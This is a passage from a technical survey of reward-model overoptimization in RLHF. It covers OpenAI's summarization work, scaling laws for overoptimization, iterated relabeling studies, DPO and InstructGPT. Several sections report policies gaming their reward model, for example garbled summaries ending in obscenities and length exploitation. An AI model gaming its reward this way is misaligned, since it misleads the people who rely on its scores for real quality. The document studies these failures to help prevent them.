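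The summaries were much better. In about 70% of cases, labelers preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries to those the Reddit users had written, and the 1.3-billion-parameter policy beat a 12-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate human summaries. It is hard to say how much of this came from the change of schedule, because the team had also used larger models and better labelers, and had trained the policy to imitate human summaries before reinforcement learning began. This imitation training should have reduced distribution shift on its own, since a policy that already writes decent summaries needs to change less. nostalgebraist also objected that the people who supplied the training labels seemed to have done the final evaluation, so their preference for a model trained on their own choices was unsurprising.

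Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and OpenAI found that its policies learned to write the longest summaries the setup allowed. When the researchers corrected for length, the preference for the 6.7-billion-parameter policy fell from 70% to 65%. The learned preference for length needed an outside limit, and the cap on length kept the policy from producing summaries far longer than any that people had compared.

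More labels of the same general kind brought modest gains. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. But accuracy on ordinary summaries does not show what happens when training pushes a policy toward summaries the reward model overrates.

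### Pushing a policy too far against rm3

The team trained several policies against rm3, each with a different KL penalty, and labelers compared the policies' summaries with the human-written ones. With a strong penalty, the summaries improved much as the reward model predicted. As the researchers weakened the penalty, predicted quality kept rising, but people's actual preference leveled off and then fell. Among heavily optimized policies, the reward model's score was anti-correlated with human preference.

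"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" includes an example of an overoptimized summary. A 28-year-old snowboarder had asked whether he was too old to take up gymnastics. The overoptimized summarization model wrote that a "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", and ended with a string of obscenities and a plea to change a policy that the post never mentions. Other overoptimized summaries ended with nearly the same plea, whatever the post was about. No labeler would have asked for this, but the reward model gave it a high score, presumably because it had not been trained on anything similar and was extrapolating.

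The best summaries had roughly the same predicted reward as the top 1% of human-written summaries in the dataset. This is consistent with the reward model being reliable up to about the best text it had seen and unreliable beyond that, though one observation cannot establish a general stopping rule. The next year's larger models would not necessarily be safer, as one of Shah's main conclusions was that even a very large reward model does not allow unlimited optimization.

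By the time of rm3, labelers had already compared outputs from some optimized policies, so the extra rounds had not made the reward model safe against a determined search. Nor did the team repeat the test with rm4, which might have shown whether the newest labels moved the point of failure further out. What kept the final policies in the useful range was a KL penalty of suitable strength. And the researchers located that range by asking people to judge the results. (Later work with simulated labelers measured this rise and fall in enough detail to fit formulas to it.)

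Handwritten measures of quality have the same weakness. When Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n sampling to pick summaries with high ROUGE scores, quality peaked earlier and at a lower level than with the learned reward model. The reward model was useful only up to a point, but it could be optimized further than the automatic measure it replaced.

### Keeping the labelers' standards steady

Labeling standards can shift when collection lasts many months, a problem that one-time labeling mostly avoids. New people join, and experienced labelers become stricter or develop habits, so the same summary may win a comparison in March and lose it in August. Because each retraining pools old labels with new ones, the reward model is then trained on contradictory labels. Worse, researchers might mistake a change in the labelers for a change in the policy.

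Stiennon and colleagues guarded against this by including in most batches some comparisons between human-written summaries and those of a supervised model, which had only learned to imitate human-written ones. Neither source changed over time, so if labelers had preferred the model's summaries, say, 45% of the time in one batch and 60% in a later one, it would have meant that the labelers had changed. In practice, the rate stayed roughly constant, within noise.

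The check is inexpensive and more robust than the hidden questions of 2019, since researchers look for a trend across the whole group rather than trying to catch individual workers. But it covers only the kinds of differences between these two sources. Labelers could slowly come to prefer some feature of the optimized policies' summaries, such as sentences packed with facts, and this might not show in their choices between two older kinds of summary.

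### Reddit labels that worked on news

The best evidence for reusing a reward model came from applying OpenAI's Reddit-trained models to CNN and Daily Mail articles, which are more than twice as long as the Reddit posts and written in a very different style. All the human comparisons and reinforcement learning had used Reddit posts. The models had seen news articles only in pretraining, when they learned to predict text from the internet. Labelers rated the summaries from 1 to 7, and after correcting for length, OpenAI found that the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries scored higher than the human-written reference summaries.

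The reward model also transferred to news summaries, without any labels on news. The 6.7-billion-parameter model agreed with labelers on pairs of these summaries 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labelers agreed with each other (66.9%).

That is a strong result, though 66.9% is not necessarily the highest score a reward model could reach. A perfect model would always choose the summary that most labelers prefer. It would agree with a randomly chosen labeler about 67% of the time if people were unanimous about some pairs and split evenly on the rest, or about 79% of the time if all pairs were equally difficult. So the reward model may have been close to perfect on these pairs, or it may have missed much of what labelers' preferences had in common.

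The reference summaries were also fairly easy to beat. In 2019, labelers preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its reference summary 89% of the time, though those labelers tended to favor copied text. OpenAI acknowledges that the references in both datasets are not of the highest possible quality.

In the transfer from Reddit to news, the new task did not need new labels. This is weaker evidence that a policy can keep training against the same reward model. The policy had finished its reinforcement learning before it summarized any news, so training had never pushed it toward news summaries that the reward model would overrate. The 66.5% figure likewise measures agreement only on the summaries the team happened to collect. The rm3 experiment had already shown that a reward model that is accurate on ordinary Reddit summaries can fail on heavily optimized ones, and the same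 could happen on news.

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reused the human comparisons OpenAI had released, without collecting new ones, to reproduce the Reddit experiments with a different family of language models, Pythia. Their policies improved with size, and those with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters outperformed OpenAI's published 1.3-billion-parameter model. The evaluation used GPT-3.5, another language model, as the judge, so it does not establish that people would have agreed.

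The result is still a success for old labels, since people had never compared any outputs of the Pythia models. But Huang and colleagues trained new reward models on those labels instead of reusing OpenAI's reward models. The training set compared outputs from 47 different pairs of sources, including the optimized policies from OpenAI's later rounds, rather than from a single starting policy. The validation set had 241 pairs of sources, many of them absent from the training set. The new reward models were less accurate on the validation set, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the unfamiliar policies.

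## Experiments in which a large model plays the human labeler

OpenAI's 2020 curve, which showed people's preference rising and then falling as optimization continued, had few points because each one needed new human comparisons. Fitting a formula to such a curve takes many measurements of small differences, and paying people to make them all would be very expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a model in place of the human labelers.

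Researchers took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on human comparisons for its instruction-following model InstructGPT, and treated its scores as the true quality of each output. They used this simulated labeler to compare pairs of outputs, trained smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those comparisons, and then optimized a policy against one of the smaller models. Scoring an output with the simulated labeler takes little computation, so they could measure true quality at every step of the run, alongside the score that training was maximizing.

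The labeler produced 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers kept 10% of them for testing. It always chose the output it scored higher, so the labels contained no noise. Most runs used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters. The researchers set the starting policy's true score to zero and expressed true scores in standard deviations of the labeler's scores.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped, but making four passes over the same small set didn't. Above that threshold, every reward model improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. The threshold may be particular to this setup, since other results inside OpenAI contradicted the finding that larger reward models need just as many labels as smaller ones before they start to improve.

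A larger policy did not exploit the reward model more. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better and gained less than the smaller one, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the reward model's score and the true score was nearly the same for both.

### Two formulas for the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence. (Anthropic had reported earlier in 2022 that reward grows roughly in line with this square root.) Two formulas fitted the true score well:

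best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

The constant a describes how fast quality improves, and b describes how much the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. Both depend on the reward model's size and data. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the result.

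Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n sampling. Quality peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2 and returns to its starting value at d = a/b = 4.

| d | KL divergence | Outputs drawn (n) | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 nat | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 nats | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 nats | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 nats | about 24 million | 0.00 |

So a developer who draws a few hundred outputs per prompt would be near the peak, and undoing all of the gain would take an impractically large search. Reinforcement learning can go further without extra computation per answer once training is over. Its formula peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the quality is b·d, though it can't hold very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. In these runs, a was the same for every size of reward model, and only b shrank as the reward model grew. With a = 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from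 about 7 nats to 20 and raises the quality there from 1.36 to 1.79.

Gao and colleagues connect the two constants with different kinds of error. If a reward model's score were true quality plus well-behaved random noise, optimization would select partly for noise, so quality would rise more slowly than the score but never fall. They attribute this shortfall to the constant a. They expect the eventual fall in quality to come mainly from distribution shift, which they associate with b. They mention that in other experiments their optimized policies wrote very long answers where people would have preferred a short one.

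### The KL penalty worked like stopping early

The runs behind these formulas had no KL penalty. When the researchers added one, the policy reached a higher reward-model score at a given KL divergence, but its true score at that divergence did not measurably improve. The penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much as ending the run sooner would. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

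The result does not support the hope that a penalty puts the policy on a better optimization path, and developers still have to find out where to stop optimizing.

KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning required a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same improvement, presumably because some of the policy's changes are unrelated to the reward. OpenAI's 2019 style policies were therefore probably optimized much less than the best-of-n formula suggests.

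### What relabeling buys on paper

Gao and colleagues used the reinforcement-learning formula to estimate the value of batched labeling. Suppose the policy travels a total distance d in k rounds, each of length d/k, and new labels produce a new reward model before every round. If each round follows the same formula as the first, it contributes

(d/k) · (a − b·log(d/k)),

and k such rounds add up to

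d · (a − b·log d + b·log k).

Relabeling over *k* rounds adds *b*·*d*·log *k* compared with covering the same distance in one round. The benefit is larger when the policy travels further or the reward model is worse. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from five to ten. The loss that the researchers attribute to *a* does not change.

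With a = 1 and b = 0.5, a policy that travels d = 7.39 (about 55 nats) against one reward model returns to its starting quality. Two rounds of half that length raise quality by 2.56, and four rounds by 5.12. But a sensible developer with one reward model would have stopped at the peak, a gain of 1.36, so the fair comparison is between that gain and the gains from multiple rounds.

The derivation rests on two stated simplifying assumptions. One is that a and b stay constant, so the tenth reward model is as reliable around the ninth policy as the first was around the starting model. Maintaining that reliability probably takes a similar number of new labels each time. The formula therefore compares k collections of labels with one, and doesn't cover splitting a fixed number of labels into k batches. Splitting would give each reward model less data, unless the developer pooled the batches, and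 b would presumably rise.

The other assumption is that the distances add up. For small changes, the KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. The distances d add up when two rounds push the policy in the same direction. If the directions are unrelated, two steps of length 1 leave the policy only 1.41 from where it started. A later round might also undo part of an earlier one.

If the total distance is free to grow, the formula implies that every round could stop at its own peak, and k rounds would yield k times the best one-round gain, without limit. No labeler could keep finding such improvements in a summary. Gao and colleagues expect the result to hold only up to some maximum number of rounds, and they left testing this to future work.

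### Four rounds of relabeling

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used small open models. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. *AlpacaFarm*, a test bed that Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built for research on human feedback, supplied the instructions and the simulated labeler, a reward model with 7 billion parameters. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, the labeler compared them, and the team trained a new reward model and a new policy. They repeated nearly every variant with eight random seeds.

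Relabeling helped, and the gap between the reward model's score and the true score narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive true score even at such distances. Most of the improvement came by the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth in every variant.

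The results depended a good deal on how the team used the old labels. They compared training each reward model on only the newest 1,000 comparisons, on a constant-size sample from all rounds, and on everything collected so far. Using everything worked best, most visibly between 50 and 200 nats. With the smaller reward models, averaging the old models' scores or parameters did not work as well as pooling the comparisons, though averaging scores came close with the larger ones.

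The variant that used only the newest labels did worse than pooling, but it is the most informative about whether fresh labels help. Its fourth reward model learned from 1,000 comparisons, as many as the first, yet held up much better under optimization. The number of labels can't explain that difference; the labeler was now comparing answers from a different policy. Neither DeepMind's tower-building experiment nor OpenAI's 2020 summarization project included a test like this.

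The policy's starting point mattered even more. Restarting from the original model each round gave the best results. When training continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimized in the second round and never recovered, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting partway between the old starting point and the latest policy gave steady improvement on average, but runs that had badly overoptimized did not recover.

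The derivation describes a policy that continues from where the last round ended. The restarted policy instead covers the whole distance in one round with a better reward model, so the b·d·log k formula doesn't describe the recipe that worked. Wolf and colleagues didn't quite test the recipe that the formula does describe, because they used a very small KL penalty and 6,000 training steps in every round, and the policy had already passed its peak when the next labels arrived. A policy might continue safely if each round were short enough to end before the peak.

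Two features of the setup probably made relabeling look more valuable than it would be for a typical developer. Distances of 200 nats are far beyond the 6 to 10 nats of OpenAI's style policies. The setup also used 1,000 comparisons, fewer than the roughly 2,000 that Gao and colleagues needed before a reward model learned anything useful. That threshold may not apply to other models, but if a similar one applied here, the first reward model was unusually weak.

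### More labels of the old kind

A developer could also respond to overoptimization by collecting many more comparisons of the original model's outputs. Gao and colleagues found that this helps, but they had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied one in September 2026. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

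√min(log M, K).

The proof applies to a simplified model in which the true qualities of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve. The intuition is that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M draws is only about √(2·log 2M) standard deviations above the average. No method of fitting a reward model can exceed this limit, because the labels contain no information about answers that nobody compared.

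In the experiment, a simulated labeler with 70 billion parameters provided between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them. For the smallest reward model, the formula with an added constant explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, while a straight line in M explained 57%. Plain log M explained 99.0%, and its difference from the formula was not statistically significant for this model. The results therefore support very slow growth more strongly than they support the square root in the formula.

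If the KL budget is not the limit, doubling the labels multiplies the improvement by

√(log 2M / log M) = √(1 + 0.69 / log M).

Doubling the number of comparisons increases the improvement by 4.9% for a developer who has 1,000, 3.7% at 10,000 and 3.0% at 100,000. The fitted curves include the added constant, so the exact percentages would differ. Doubling the improvement would require log M to quadruple, from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion. If the KL budget is the limit, more labels add nothing. The KL budget should grow with the number of labels, but slowly, since twice as many labels justify only about 0.7 nats of further movement.

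These poor returns apply to one-time labeling. The theory assumes that someone chooses the pairs in advance, knowing nothing about the answers' quality, and every answer in the experiment came from the same fixed model. Aouad and colleagues leave training a policy, and collecting new labels as it changes, to future work.

A different theory describes what happens as the policy leaves the labeled outputs behind. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove that the reward model's average error on the current policy's outputs is at most

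C · (its root-mean-square error on the labeled distribution).

The coverage coefficient C equals 1 when the two distributions match and grows as they separate. Suppose 1% of the labeled summaries are long and the policy now writes only long ones. Each long summary is then 100 times as common as before, and C = √(0.01 × 100²) = 10. In the worst case, an error of 0.05 on the labeled distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, could become an error of 0.5. If the labels contain no long summaries at all, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. New labels on the current policy's outputs bring C back toward 1, whereas more labels on the old outputs only reduce the error on the labeled distribution. Tang and colleagues also show that new kinds of prompts and new policy behavior each contribute a separate factor, and the bound multiplies the two.

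### The same number of labels on different schedules

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, compared different schedules for collecting the same number of labels. The policy had 9 billion parameters. The simulated labeler was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It chose between answers at random according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it often picked the worse answer when the two were close in quality.

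With one-time labeling, the original model wrote all the answers. With batched labeling, the team collected 25,600 comparisons at a time from the latest policy, pooled them with the earlier ones and retrained both models from their starting points. This was much like the method that worked best for Wolf and colleagues. With continuous labeling, the team updated both models after every 64 comparisons. Batched and continuous labeling both did much better than one-time labeling with the same number of labels.

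The most efficient version needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match what one-time labeling achieved with 200,000. This tenfold saving reflects the combined effect of continuous labeling and careful selection of which pairs of answers to label. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 answers, and an ensemble of 100 small networks chose the pair on which their predictions differed most. OpenAI and DeepMind had used a similar method on Atari in 2017, with mixed results.

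The paper's main estimate, a thousandfold reduction in labeling at 1 million labels, is extrapolated from curves that end at 200,000. It implies that one-time labeling would need a billion comparisons to match that result, which is at least consistent with Aouad and colleagues' finding that old labels improve results slowly.

Earlier versions of continuous labeling also improved for a while and then collapsed, which Asghari and colleagues prevented by adding a small positive constant to every training signal. They tuned each schedule by trial and error and don't give enough detail for others to reproduce the results. The same simulated labeler also graded the finished policies, which favors whichever method best learned the labeler's preferences. Matching those preferences counts as success when the labeler is fixed, but Ziegler and colleagues had called it perilous to have the same people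 provide the labels and evaluate the results.

### When retraining strengthens a mistake

Relabeling doesn't always correct the reward model. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) points out that the policy's outputs determine what the next reward model learns from, while ordinary reinforcement learning treats the reward model as fixed. The paper shows that the policy can settle on outputs that the reward model overrates, and that retraining on those outputs can reinforce the error.

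In the small test environment, the policy first approached the best action and then drifted away from it, although correct labels kept arriving. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent true quality. Such a model can fit the latest outputs well and still reward changes that make them worse. Larger reward models helped considerably. The reward model in the main test also trained on only the 50 most recent samples, which is nearly the opposite of pooling. These results cast doubt on the assumption that a and b stay constant across rounds, but they don't show that large reward models with pooled data behave this way. A correction was also tested on a language model with 1 billion parameters, and the version that didn't need access to the true preferences won 55% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

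*Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports that, in a setup closer to ordinary practice, relabeling was slow to correct an unwanted bias that reinforcement learning amplified. In each new round, the researchers sampled answers to 2,560 new prompts, had the language model GPT-4.1 rank them, pooled the rankings with the earlier data and trained again from the initial model. The bias grew as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first. Its growth slowed in the fourth, and the amplification was largely gone only in the fifth, with some loss in answer quality. Wolf and colleagues saw gains flatten after three rounds, but a developer who stopped at that point in this experiment would have concluded that relabeling doesn't work.

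### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Since 2023 many developers have skipped the reward model and trained the policy directly on comparisons. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the rule that the best policy under a KL penalty has probabilities proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β). Solving for the reward gives β · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), plus a term that is the same for all answers to a prompt. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry loss leaves a formula that contains only the policy:

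loss = −log σ(β · log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β · log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)]).

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimization occurs even when there is no separate reward network for the policy to exploit. They trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on OpenAI's Reddit comparisons, using DPO and two related methods, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. As they loosened the KL constraint, quality rose and then fell. With loose constraints, most runs peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The largest model overoptimized less, and hardly at all with IPO, one of the related methods.

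Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the results support the hump-shaped curve more strongly than the formula's logarithmic term.

Policies can drift because comparisons don't determine how much probability goes to answers nobody compared. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contain one judgment that A beats B and one that B beats A. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's. A policy that splits its probability evenly between A and B has the smallest possible loss, but so does one that gives them equally tiny probabilities and almost always answers C, which nobody compared. Rafailov and colleagues observed this kind of drift in a toy problem, where all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. Removing the reward model therefore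 does not solve the problem of labels collected only once. It also removes one chance to notice problems, because training produces no new outputs to inspect unless the developer deliberately samples some.

### How far a simulated labeler resembles a person

Ackermann and colleagues defend the simulated setup by arguing that a small reward model imitating a large one faces the same difficulty as a large reward model imitating people. This analogy is reasonable for the gap in complexity but weaker in other respects, and the differences don't all shift the results in the same direction.

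The simulated labeler in the 2022 study was a reward model from the same family of networks as the models trained on its labels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may be substantially correlated. If the labeler and a model trained on its labels both overrate the same strange output, the experiment counts that output as an improvement. The labeler's scores are also extrapolations once the policy's outputs are very different from those people compared. Real overoptimization could therefore begin earlier than it does in the fitted curves.

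People are also less consistent. Dubois and colleagues tested whether a language model could stand in for them, and found that GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other (66%). But policies trained on GPT-4's labels did not show the overoptimization that appeared with human labels. The simulation reproduced it only after the team built a pool of 13 simulated annotators and flipped a quarter of the labels at random. That version ranked training methods almost exactly as the human data did, with a correlation of 0.98. Agreement on individual pairs is evidently a weak test of whether two labelers will lead to the same training results. Noise can't be the whole cause of overoptimization, however, since the 2022 labeler made no random errors and the true score still fell.

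In commercial use, developers can compare a reward model's predictions with the judgments of actual people. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a language model that its developers improved version by version. Their reward model predicted that new versions would win 53.6% to 57.6% of comparisons with the previous one, but with human evaluators they won 50.2% to 52.5%. The new versions were better, as predicted, but by a much smaller margin. The twelfth release got worse because training had overfitted to the reward model. The developers then set a limit of 65% on the predicted win rate, with 60% as the target, and treated anything higher as a warning.

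Simulations of this kind do not cover cases where the labels themselves are wrong, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work. If the simulated labeler had shared the preference of OpenAI's 2019 labelers for copied sentences, that preference would have counted as true quality.

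## InstructGPT, 2022: a product trained mostly on one collection of comparisons

InstructGPT is the best early evidence that something close to one-time labeling can work. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was trained to predict how a text continues, so it often responded to an instruction with more instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained versions of it with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters to do what customers asked. Customers wanted stories, advertisements, ideas and answers to questions, and only about 4% of their requests were for summaries, so one reward model had to judge far more kinds of text than in 2020.

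OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a screening test. The work had three stages:

| Stage | Training prompts | What labelers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | about 13,000 | An example answer |
| Reward model | about 33,000 | A ranking of 4 to 9 model answers |
| Reinforcement learning | about 31,000 | Nothing |

In the last stage the policy wrote 256,000 answers, about eight per prompt, and the reward model scored all of them.

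### Thirty-six comparisons from nine answers

A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so 4 answers give 6 comparisons and 9 give 36. 33,000 rankings would have contained between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons before the team dropped ties, compared with the 64,700 used to train OpenAI's last summarization reward model. Ranking also reduces reading, since a labeler reads nine answers instead of the 72 in 36 separate pairs.

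But the 36 pairs from one ranking of nine answers carry less information than 36 separate judgments. If a labeler puts A above B and B above C, then A's win over C follows. There are 362,880 ways to order nine answers, while 36 independent choices have about 69 billion possible outcomes. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because the same answer appeared in up to eight different pairs. They fixed this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single training example and averaging the usual loss over them. The network then had to process each answer only once, and its accuracy on held-out comparisons improved a good deal. The number of prompts is therefore a better guide than the number of pairs to how much information the reward model received.

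### Whose answers the labelers ranked

Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeat the last two stages, each time collecting comparisons on the current best policy. They did only a little of this themselves. They write that "most of our comparison data comes from our supervised policies", which had only learned to imitate example answers. Some came from policies already trained with reinforcement learning, but they don't give the share.

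Even a small share could have mattered. If the final policy writes only one kind of answer, raising that kind's share of the labels from 1% to 10% lowers the coverage coefficient in Tang and colleagues' error bound from 10 to about 3. So InstructGPT isn't a pure case of one-time labeling, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how much it departed from one.

### How well the result held up

OpenAI tested the models on prompts from customers whose data it had kept out of training. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt also included worked examples. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

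Those margins include whatever the imitation stage contributed. InstructGPT won 73% of comparisons with the 175-billion-parameter imitation model, which comes closer to isolating what the reward model and reinforcement learning added.

The labelers who supplied the training labels also did most of this judging, an arrangement that had worried OpenAI in 2019. So Ouyang and colleagues hired new labelers from the same two companies, without giving them the screening test. The new labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labelers.

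The team also divided its original labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time and the other four groups' choices 72.4% of the time. An appendix swaps these figures, but the main text is probably right, since the swap would mean the models were more accurate on labelers whose choices they hadn't been trained on. Training labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

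A loss of 3 points is small, which suggests that developers don't need new labels for every new group of similar raters. But the test didn't measure whether they need new labels for a new policy, because the fifth group had ranked the same kinds of answers as the other four. A reward model could pass this test and still fail on text from a heavily optimized policy.

The labels also seemed to carry over to new tasks. More than 96% of the data was in English and very little of it involved code, yet InstructGPT could follow instructions in French and answer questions about programs. Long Ouyang suspected this was because customers' requests were so varied, according to *OpenAI's InstructGPT*, Andresen's (2022) write-up of a talk Ouyang gave. But the evidence is a handful of hand-picked prompts, and when asked in Swedish for a story about a frog, the model wrote one mostly in English.

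### Why so little relabeling may have been enough

Unlike the Atari agents of 2017, InstructGPT's policy was already competent when reinforcement learning began and needed to change relatively little. Most of the ranked answers came from models similar to this starting policy.

Reinforcement learning was also short. The model produced 256,000 answers in training, about an eighth as many as OpenAI's 2019 policies did, and the team found no benefit in training the 1.3-billion-parameter model for longer.

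Training also used a KL penalty, with β set to 0.02. The team tried other values and had people rate the results. Ratings were poor with no penalty and at β = 2, a hundred times the usual setting. But 0.02 is still a weak penalty. At the optimum of the penalized objective, overrating an answer by one point would multiply its odds by e^50, or about 5 × 10²¹. The penalty can't have contained the reward model's errors on its own, so stopping training early probably did much to limit their effect. That would fit the finding by Gao and colleagues that a KL penalty acts much like early stopping.

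During reinforcement learning, OpenAI kept training the final models on some of GPT-3's original text, because they were otherwise getting worse at tasks such as translation and reading comprehension. This may also have limited their drift.

A related project had less success with a similar mix of labels. *WebGPT* (2021) describes a version of GPT-3 that searches the web before answering a question. Its reward model learned from about 16,000 comparisons, mostly of answers from imitation models and best-of-n sampling. When the reward model picked the best of 64 answers, people preferred it to an ordinary answer from the imitation model 68% of the time. When the model was instead trained with reinforcement learning against the same reward model, people preferred its answers only 58% of the time.

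The WebGPT researchers offer several possible explanations for the 10-point gap. One is that the reward model had seen few answers from policies trained with reinforcement learning, which made it easier for such policies to exploit. Others are that 64 attempts let the model visit many more websites, and that reinforcement learning needs careful tuning. So we can't attribute the whole gap to missing labels, but it is a reason not to assume that InstructGPT's method would work as well elsewhere.

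### The comparison OpenAI didn't make

Ouyang and colleagues showed that comparisons collected mostly early on can produce a large improvement. They didn't train a second policy after a further round of labeling, or one using only comparisons of imitation models' answers, so their results don't show how much more OpenAI would have gained by using the same labeling hours on the newest policy's answers. The later simulations found that doing this greatly reduced the labeling needed.

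The model's remaining faults suggest some places where new labels would have helped. InstructGPT's answer to a question about what happens when you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin was that there was no way to predict it accurately. Its answer to a question about why it is important to eat socks after meditating was a list of several theories. The team suspected that the hedging came partly from their instructions to labelers to reward humility, and that the sock problem came from having few training prompts with false premises. They thought that deliberately collecting data on such failures could greatly reduce both. For the hedging, they would presumably have had to change the instructions too.

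A developer can also need new labels because its own standards have changed, even if the policy has not. OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness to the user first while it was collecting training labels, then changed the priorities to truthfulness and harmlessness for the final evaluations, because "this is what we really care about". The reward model had learned the earlier priorities, and InstructGPT would explain how to shoplift if asked. Andresen writes that making it less harmful would probably take more human feedback.

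### The people who stayed in the loop

Fresh human input reached InstructGPT through its prompts. OpenAI's first instruction-following model had to learn from prompts that labelers made up, since customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions. OpenAI released that model in January 2021, according to its *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). For the next models, users of that early version wrote 80% of the reward-model prompts and all of the prompts for reinforcement learning.

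Prompts determine what labelers judge. OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Both versions did worse than the imitation model, which had 13,000 prompts, and labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. Much of the public data consisted of tasks with easily checked answers, such as classification, while customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming. Labelers working from invented prompts in 2020 might well have missed what customers wanted.

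People also rated the optimized policies during development, and the team used these ratings to choose the strength of the KL penalty, the batch size and the final models. The ratings never entered the reward model, so they don't count as relabeling. The reward model's score could not have replaced them, though, because removing the KL penalty lets training push that score higher.

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) reports that training InstructGPT took about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2% of the computing used for GPT-3's original training. Divided equally among 40 contractors, the feedback would be 500 hours each, or about three months of full-time work.

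### From the paper to the products

InstructGPT models became the default on OpenAI's paid service in January 2022. OpenAI said in a footnote that these deployed models used the same human feedback as the models in the paper, but a "similar but slightly different training method". Many people missed this. The LessWrong post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrects its author's assumption that two of the deployed models, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, had been trained with reinforcement learning.

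A commenter on the post explains that OpenAI had instead trained text-davinci-002 to imitate example answers and model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. That method doesn't need a reward model. Jan Leike of OpenAI said the highly rated outputs came from "a mix of previously trained models". Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* describes the next version, text-davinci-003, as the one trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model. The commercial success of the earlier versions is therefore evidence that human labels can be reused, but not much evidence of how long a reward model stays reliable.

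OpenAI moved further from one-time labeling with ChatGPT, released in November 2022. Trainers held conversations with the chatbot. OpenAI then picked some of the chatbot's messages at random, sampled alternative replies, and had trainers rank them to make comparisons for the reward model (OpenAI, 2022). It then used reinforcement learning to train the chatbot with that reward model, and wrote that it "performed several iterations of this process." This seems to mean that labeling was done in batches, with people ranking the chatbot's own replies in each round. OpenAI didn't say how many rounds there were, how many rankings each one used, or how much the chatbot improved between rounds.

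Repeating the process didn't eliminate overoptimization. ChatGPT was often wordy and overused certain phrases, which OpenAI attributed partly to overoptimization and partly to its trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more thorough. A reward model trained on more rankings from trainers with this preference would still have rewarded length.

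## Weekly retraining at Anthropic, 2022

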